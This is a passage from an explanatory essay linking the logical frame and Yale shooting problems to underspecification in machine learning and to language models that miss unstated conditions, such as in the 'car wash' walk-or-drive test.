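A program that accepts only what is true in every minimal model can conclude that the gun is loaded in S1 and that Fred is alive in S2. About S3, it can conclude only that Fred is alive or dead.

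Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic, in McDermott's own system, and when they replaced the situation calculus with another way of describing time. They found this surprising because there is only one default rule. In the Nixon example, a rule about Quakers conflicts with a rule about Republicans. Here the inertia rule conflicts with itself, because assuming that either the wait or the shooting is normal forces the other to be abnormal.

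### What each repair adds

Yoav Shoham proposed one repair, which is to prefer stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. We start at S0 and assume that each event is normal until the axioms force us to stop. The loading and the wait both count as normal, so the gun is still loaded and the shot kills Fred. This preference about time wasn't in the axioms, and it isn't always sensible. Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

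*Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) describes a "murder mystery" in which the same preference for later abnormalities gives the wrong answer. Fred is alive at the start, and we don't know whether the gun is loaded. Somebody shoots and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. We would conclude that the gun was loaded and the shot killed him, but the program concludes that he survived the shot and died during the wait. If we reverse the preference, Fred dies at the right time, but the program still can't conclude that the gun was loaded.

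Another group of repairs adds knowledge about causes. We state that shooting a loaded gun causes Fred's death, and that nothing changes without a cause. Waiting has no listed effects, so the gun stays loaded. This also solves the murder mystery, because a loaded gun is the only explanation for Fred's death that doesn't require a new causal rule.

Indirect effects are harder to handle. Baker and Ginsberg add the fact that Fred is dead exactly when he isn't alive. The program should infer that shooting Fred causes him to be dead, but it may instead conclude that loading the gun kills him. Turner shows that the direction of a causal rule matters too. In ordinary logic, "if Fred isn't alive, he isn't walking" is equivalent to "if Fred is walking, he is alive". A program that reads the second form as a causal rule might plan to revive Fred by making him walk. Turner therefore uses one-way rules,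 so that causing Fred not to be alive also causes him not to walk.

Reiter's successor state axioms give the right answer by ordinary deduction. Under one axiom, Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before it and the action wasn't shooting him with a loaded gun. A similar axiom for "loaded" lists every action that loads or unloads the gun. Waiting isn't one of them, so in the original story the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In the murder mystery, waiting can't have killed Fred, so the shot did, and the gun must have been loaded.

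As with the cat and the cup, this works only if the lists of causes are complete, so the program is wrong if a friend of Fred's secretly unloads the gun during the wait.

Baker and Ginsberg's repair changes what counts as an abnormality. In the original axioms, shooting is abnormal in a particular situation, so a story in which Fred is never alive while the gun is loaded doesn't contain that abnormality. They instead attach abnormality to the combination "alive and loaded", and assume that every consistent combination of facts occurs in some situation, even if that situation isn't part of the story. Shooting in that combination is then abnormal in every model. The rival story, in which the gun becomes unloaded, still has this abnormality and adds another, so it isn't minimal. The method needs a complete description of every state, which they admit is a fairly restrictive condition.

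Hanks and McDermott didn't think repairs like these would rescue the original idea that one simple method would minimise abnormality correctly in any subject. They argued that if we have to look for a new criterion whenever the program gives the wrong answer, "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion" and the logic only records it afterwards. I think they were right that the four axioms weren't enough to rule out the rival story. But some additions are better than others. The preference for late changes works only when we reason forwards in time. The causal rules also work for the murder mystery, which suggests that they describe something about guns and don't just produce the expected answer.

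### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar failure in machine learning, underspecification, in which models with equally good test scores behave differently in use.

One of their illustrations is the standard mathematical model of an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days an infection lasts. Suppose we observe a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Two possible explanations are

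β = 0.3 and D = 10, since 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2;

β = 0.45 and D = 4, since 0.45 − 1/4 = 0.2.

The early case counts are almost the same in both models. But each infected person infects 3 others in the first model and 1.8 in the second, so the share of the population infected at one time peaks at 30% in the first and 12% in the second. Finding out how long patients stay infectious would settle the choice between them, while counting early cases more carefully wouldn't help much.

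In their main experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed. This number determines details unrelated to the task, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of a common design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between networks. When they pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, chance variation in the choice of images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

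Networks with similar scores also labeled many of the same photographs differently. On average, two of the networks disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary test photographs and on 50.9% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

The medical experiments followed the same design. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They also compared how copies of a network that classifies skin conditions performed across patients' skin types. The copies performed almost equally well on the usual test but differed on these more specific ones. A hospital that tested one copy on a new camera would therefore learn little about how well another copy would perform on it.

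D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use, in which the model that does best on the training data is the wrong one for its intended use. The pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-rays may have had such a mismatch, if the hooks helped it score well.

The pixelation results also show that underspecification leaves much of the failure unexplained. Accuracy fell by 56 points on average, while the typical difference between seeds was 2.4 points. If the 50 scores follow a bell curve, the best network should score about 5 points above the average, at roughly 25%, which is still very poor. In the Yale problem, one of the two minimal models is the intended story, but here probably none of the 50 networks is one that anybody wanted. Another training procedure might produce a network with the same ImageNet score that also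 copes with pixelation, but changing the seed doesn't.

### Do other researchers find the same thing?

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in a speech recogniser built on a language model. They adapted it six times with 460 hours of clear recordings of people reading books aloud. On new recordings of the same kind, the six versions' word error rates (roughly, the percentage of words a system gets wrong) were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The version that did best on the clear recordings did worst on Common Voice.

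All six versions started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout turned off, at least 78% of the variation remained on the measures checked. The order of the training recordings alone may therefore change how well a system works on other speakers.

Ginjala and colleagues also tested whether more data would help. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Adding another 500 hours of more difficult recordings reduced it but didn't remove it. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because they had only six seeds and their attempt to separate the two effects didn't give a statistically significant result.

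Seeds don't always matter this much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds in each of 96 configurations and tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and the difference was no more than 0.160 in nine cases out of ten. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied methods trained to estimate how far a language model's answers can be trusted. Results varied more between seeds as the test data became less like the training data, but the overall pattern of decline was the same for every seed. Much of the damage was common to all the seeds, as it was with the pixelated photographs.

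Researchers still have to allow for the variation when they compare systems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds it to a statistical test used in medical imaging, so it takes more evidence to claim that one model is better than another. Ginjala and colleagues measured unfairness between ethnic groups as the gap between the highest and lowest error rates, divided by the overall error rate. Their rough threshold for their own case is that two systems trained once each have to differ by more than 0.30 on this measure before the difference exceeds what a change of seed could produce.

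### How close is the parallel?

Minimising abnormality allows both a story in which Fred dies and one in which he survives, and a network can score highly on ImageNet whether or not it can recognise pixelated photographs. In both cases, people had a further requirement in mind that they left out of the criterion.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't fix either problem. Suppose we give the program 100 records of other guns that stayed loaded while their owners waited. McCarthy's axioms count abnormalities separately for each fact, event and situation, so the records don't change what the axioms imply about this gun, and both minimal models remain. A learning system would do better here because it could learn from the records that waiting doesn't unload guns. But if it learned only from unpixelated photographs, it would have trouble with pixelated ones, however many examples it had.

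The remedies are also alike in that both add the missing requirement. D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests designed for a particular use, such as working with a new camera, and training constraints that reflect what the user needs. If many models score equally well, adding such a constraint needn't lower the score. Likewise, a causal rule about guns rules out the rival story without contradicting any of the four axioms.

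The main difference is whether the user learns that the models disagree. In the Yale problem, we can list both minimal models, and a cautious program returns "alive or dead". That answer is weak but true, and the user can see from it that the axioms don't settle the matter. Nobody can list all the networks that would have reached 75.9% on ImageNet. Training returns one of them, and the user can't tell from its label for a pixelated photograph that another seed would have produced a different label.

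According to Hanks and McDermott, Reiter saw default reasoning as selecting one consistent set of conclusions and keeping it until new information forces a change. A trained network resembles this kind of reasoner, except that the random seed determines the selection and the network has no list of alternatives to return to.

### Asking several networks

We can recover some of the caution by training several networks with different seeds, which is called a deep ensemble. If they all give the same label, the system uses it, and if the labels differ, it reports the alternatives or refers the case to a person. This resembles accepting only what is true in every minimal model, but an ensemble contains a small sample of the possible networks.

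Suppose 5% of the networks that training could produce would label a certain photograph differently from the rest. In an ensemble of five randomly chosen networks, the chance that all five give the majority's label is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the ensemble will usually show no disagreement. It would need 59 networks to have a 95% chance of including at least one that disagrees.

Small ensembles can still be useful. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested networks that outline brain tumours in scans. When the scans were artificially degraded, a single network's confidence barely changed, but disagreement among three networks rose by about 23% for severe uneven brightness and 31% for severe blur. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement between models was a good guide to which models would do well on unfamiliar data. The rank correlation between agreement and performance was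 0.926 on one collection and 0.979 on another (1 is a perfect match in order).

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that deep ensembles did better than substitutes that need fewer computing resources at classifying images, matching confidence to accuracy and detecting unfamiliar inputs. But even the deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 95.2% on normal photographs to 57.5% on heavily corrupted ones, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from under 1 percentage point to about 21.

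Averaging models' predictions or taking a vote always produces an answer, unlike checking whether the models disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of up to 50 networks never did better on pixelated photographs than the best single network. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined several detectors of AI-generated images and got 94.7% accuracy on one collection, but only 50% on another. The second collection had 80 images, so the exact figure is uncertain, but combining the detectors gave no visible protection against the drop in accuracy.

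Models that agree can also be wrong. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) used three classifiers to diagnose faults in machine bearings under operating conditions absent from the training data. All three agreed in 28.2% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 28.7% of those. When only two agreed, the answer was wrong 72.9% of the time. A factory that acted only on unanimous answers would avoid many errors, but it would have no diagnosis for nearly three-quarters of all cases and a wrong diagnosis for about 8%.

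*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that if the members of an ensemble converge on similar solutions, the estimated uncertainty will be low even when their shared prediction is wrong. Using different models doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

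Cautious inference in logic has the same weakness. When the leak in McCarthy's boat was not recorded, the axioms had only one minimal model, in which the boat could cross, so there was no disagreement to detect.

A request to a language model can also fit several programs, much as the Yale axioms fit several stories. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short programming tasks with details left out, so that more than one program could meet the description. Each model wrote ten programs per task. All ten behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test. On those tasks, a user who compared the ten programs would see no sign that the description had another reading.

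## Do language models still miss conditions that nobody stated?

McCarthy's program had no sentences about leaks because nobody had written any. Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text, which surely include thousands of remarks about leaking boats, missing oars and cars that won't start. If the old problems came only from a shortage of written knowledge, these models should not have them.

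On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question that tests whether language models miss unstated conditions: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, where some commenters linked the mistake to the frame problem.

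### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published a few days later, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through the software company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right.

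The wrong answers mostly explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving on the odd grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. It gave the same argument in all ten repeats but chose walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking.

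Ten runs can't establish that a model is reliable. A model that is right 74% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting ten out of ten.

Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models beat that rate, and GPT-5 came close to it with seven out of ten. (Wunderlich counts 48 models below the human rate, but the published scores give 46.)

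### Walking to a coffee shop instead

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how the answer depends on distance. They used seven models with downloadable weights, which let them compute the probability of each answer directly. Their score is

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

so a positive score favours walking. They computed it at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop.

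Distance matters if you want coffee, but you need the car at the car wash however close it is. A model that treated the need for the car as a firm condition would have a negative score at every distance. Instead, each model's car-wash curve had much the same shape as its coffee curve but was lower.

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking, and 4.9 for the car wash, or about 130 to 1. Changing the purpose of the trip from coffee to the car wash cut the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

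Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it barely preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a small downward shift was enough to give the right answer. Its car-wash score still fell as the distance grew, as did the scores of the models that got the question wrong.

Li and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday prompts and tested 14 models on them. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated condition overrides a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price. The models got 84.2% of those right on average. When the condition was that some object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash, accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of condition, such as a shop being closed or a tool being unable to do the job. On the car-wash type, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. In 19 scenarios that came in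 three versions with cues of different strength, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

### Would the model also drive to buy a gift card?

Suppose one model recommends driving because the car has to be at the car wash, and another recommends driving whatever you ask. Both get the original question right. We can tell them apart by asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car to be there.

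Li and colleagues turned this into a measure called selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R.

Here p_A is how often a model picks the option that the condition calls for, such as driving, when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it picks the same option after a small edit removes the condition. The model that responds to the condition scores 1 − 0 = 1. The one that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking scores 0 − 0 = 0.

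They tested ten models on 100 pairs of scenarios. In one pair the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which matters because a couch is too heavy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four out of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. These are some of the results:

| | Condition applies (p_A) | Condition removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
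| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

All ten models applied absent conditions in 12% to 39% of trials, more often than the raters did. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy (the p_A column) but fourth on selectivity. The raters' score is slightly inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

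So models make two opposite mistakes. They miss a condition that applies, as McCarthy's program did with the unrecorded leak, or they act on one that doesn't, like someone who won't board a sound rowboat in case it leaks. They acted on conditions that didn't apply about equally often for every kind of condition. They missed conditions mostly in the car-wash type, where they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for the other types. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

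An automatic grader can distort these results. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade the answers and told it which condition a scenario was meant to test, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong.

### A fact the models already have

The models don't seem to lack the fact that a car must be present to be washed. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times, with the distance raised to 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 cases. That follow-up practically states the answer, but it wouldn't have worked if the model lacked that fact. In another twenty trials, Jo supplied the user's details, including that the car was parked in the driveway, and the model got only six right.

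Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether an unstated condition applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open models. The prompts with and without the condition also differ in wording, so the classifier may have relied partly on that difference.

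Their second experiment is more informative. They copied the internal activity from a prompt that stated the condition into a run where the prompt left it out. In Qwen3-14B this moved the answer strongly towards the correct option. In GPT-OSS-20B it did almost nothing, even though the classifier could find the information there. Two models are too few to generalise from, but at least in these two, having the information did not guarantee that the model used it.

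In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers to each that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Adding more numbers made the models do worse. These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose requests that a model had already failed.

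They then went back to cases where a model had noticed the problem but helped with the task anyway. When they asked four of the models about the underlying fact on its own, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. This is not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem.

A model may fail to use a fact it has because it has learned to give the answer that is usually right. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 questions about whether to walk or drive a short distance, the car isn't needed at the other end. A model that always recommended walking would be right 99% of the time, and its developers would have little reason to notice the exception. The distance curves fit this explanation well, although nobody has counted such questions in the training data.

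The other possibility is that the model has the fact but doesn't treat it as relevant to the choice, which is the philosophers' version of the frame problem. I think both explanations can be true, because a habit is one way of settling what matters without considering it, and it fails when an unusual fact matters. But a habit of recommending short walks can't explain why models also apply conditions that are absent. Explaining that would require a second habit, of caution, whereas poor judgement of relevance would produce both mistakes.

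### Perhaps the question is unclear

Some people blamed the question. This is partly fair, because asking "walk or drive?" suggests that both are sensible. A listener might guess that the car is already at the car wash, or that the speaker only wants to look at the prices. We expect whoever sets a river-crossing puzzle to mention any bridge, and we might similarly expect someone with only one workable option not to ask which to take.

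The human results lend this some support, as 28.5% of people chose walking. Carelessness could also explain them, but if everyone who paid attention chose driving and everyone else picked at random, 57% of the 10,000 people must have picked at random. The car-wash scenario also failed the human validation that Li and colleagues required for their 100 pairs. That doesn't prove it is ambiguous, since a scenario could also fail for sounding unnatural or for a problem with its edited version.

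Still, the models mostly justified walking by the short distance, the fuel saved and the benefit to the environment. A few answers treated the car as already there. In Wunderlich's test, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. But ambiguity can't explain the mistakes on the 100 pairs, where raters agreed on the answers.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, offers another defence, that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. This probably explains some of the failures, but DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, got only 57.8% of the car-wash-type prompts right in the 500-prompt test.

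### Can a better prompt fix it?

Jo's study suggests an easy remedy. When Jo instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order, it got 17 out of 20 right with no extra facts. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Adding the user's details raised the score to 19, and adding background about the trip raised it to 20.

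The remedy worked much less often inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its own, the instruction worked in all 100 trials. Jo then added it to a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, and the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One response began by recommending walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

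Wu and colleagues had more success with three short instructions, all of which made the two models they tested better at spotting impossible requests. The most effective instruction told the model to check first whether the task was feasible. But their main results don't include feasible requests, so we can't tell whether the models also became more likely to misjudge those as impossible.

The paired scenarios let Li and colleagues check for that side effect. They told four models to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction gave a statistically reliable improvement, raising selectivity by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent conditions 31 percentage points more often and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy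 on the original scenarios barely changed, so a test using only those scenarios would not have revealed the problem.

### Blocks, crates and a trip to the library

Two studies from 2025 refer to the old problems by name. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, worked with puzzles in which a series of actions moves blocks, crates or trucks around, and the model has to answer questions about the result. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and found four common kinds of error. One was misreading the starting state, and they linked the other three to the old problems:

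- **Frame problem.** After an action, the model changed facts about objects that the action hadn't touched, or failed to update those it had.
- **Ramification problem.** The model missed indirect effects. After someone lifted one block off another, it didn't register that the lower block now had nothing on top.
- **Qualification problem.** The model overlooked the stated preconditions of an action, or made up extra ones.

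The last label fits only loosely, because McCarthy's difficulty was that nobody can list every precondition, whereas here the prompt listed them all and the model failed to follow the list. STRIPS also kept untouched facts the same automatically, in 1970. Wu and Liu don't say how many errors of each kind there were, so we can't tell which was most common.

Their remedy resembles STRIPS. The model writes out the starting state, and a separate request then updates it for each action. This helps because small errors add up. A model that handles each step correctly 98% of the time will get through 19 steps without a mistake only 68% of the time. On questions about the effects of actions in one set of puzzles, the method raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 52% to 100%. It sometimes lowered the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

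Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that some models may be acquiring the abilities that the frame problem requires. Oka asked 12 models, one of them in two versions, to act as a city guide helping someone reach a library. The prompt listed ten facts, including a building about to collapse, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. The models had to sort the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, then revise the route after learning that a path had closed. Out of 60 points, ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while the small open models scored between 0 and 28.

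I doubt the test can show this. Sorting ten facts is much easier than finding the one that matters among everything you know, which is what Dennett's robots struggled to do. The car-wash question, for example, doesn't list "the car is at home" among the facts to consider. ChatGPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own.

### What about the models of late 2026?

The models in those two studies are now old, and even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 date from April 2026. The car-wash question has also become a poor test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that models no longer fall for it because the example has been widely shared on Reddit and "It's been learned." If so, the car wash is now a known exception, like a leak that somebody has added to McCarthy's axioms. A fairer test needs conditions that have not been so widely shared, such as the one about new tyres.

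*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested newer models on a related skill. Each model received invented letters, receipts and logbook notes that contained a logic puzzle but did not state the question. It had to work out what the problem was, solve it and take the action that the documents' rules required. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.1% of these cases. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 22.0%, although it was second best of the 25 models at recovering the facts. Stating the question raised most models' scores by 9 to 37 percentage points.

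This suggests that some recent models still have trouble turning recovered facts into the right action. But the task differs from the car-wash problem. Eisner's documents contain all the clues except a few pieces of general knowledge, which notes in the margin hint at. Nobody tells a model what to look for, but it doesn't have to think of a condition that the documents never mention.

### Does learning dissolve the frame problem?

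Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that a program needs rules for relevance and further rules for applying them, saw some promise in neural networks. Experience changes how a network responds, so it doesn't have to look up stored facts and decide which ones matter. But in his 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he warned that a network may not generalise from its examples as we would. He thought it would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body like ours, to find the same things similar. The distance curves illustrate his worry well, since the models treated a trip to the car wash much like a trip for coffee.

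Pim Haselager and Hans van Rappard argued in 1998 that the frame problem is no less serious for neural networks than for programs that reason with sentences. They argued this partly because they doubted that networks could handle large amounts of structured knowledge. That doubt now looks mistaken, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it alone, because a network can contain the knowledge and still not use it.

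Learning does seem to remove one part of the problem, the need to search through everything the system knows before answering. Dennett's last robot was listing things to ignore when the bomb went off, whereas a language model answers in seconds without examining its knowledge fact by fact. In 2005, Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed something similar for the human mind, with many specialised processes working in parallel and competing for attention, so that no central process has to search through everything. This explains how a system can answer in time, but the answer may still leave out the fact that mattered.

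Drew McDermott replied to Fodor that people overlook things too, and more than a quarter of the people in the car-wash survey did. But people's mistakes are distributed differently from the models'. If you ask ten people, most will probably tell you to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, 33 models gave the wrong answer every time, so asking one of those again wouldn't have helped.
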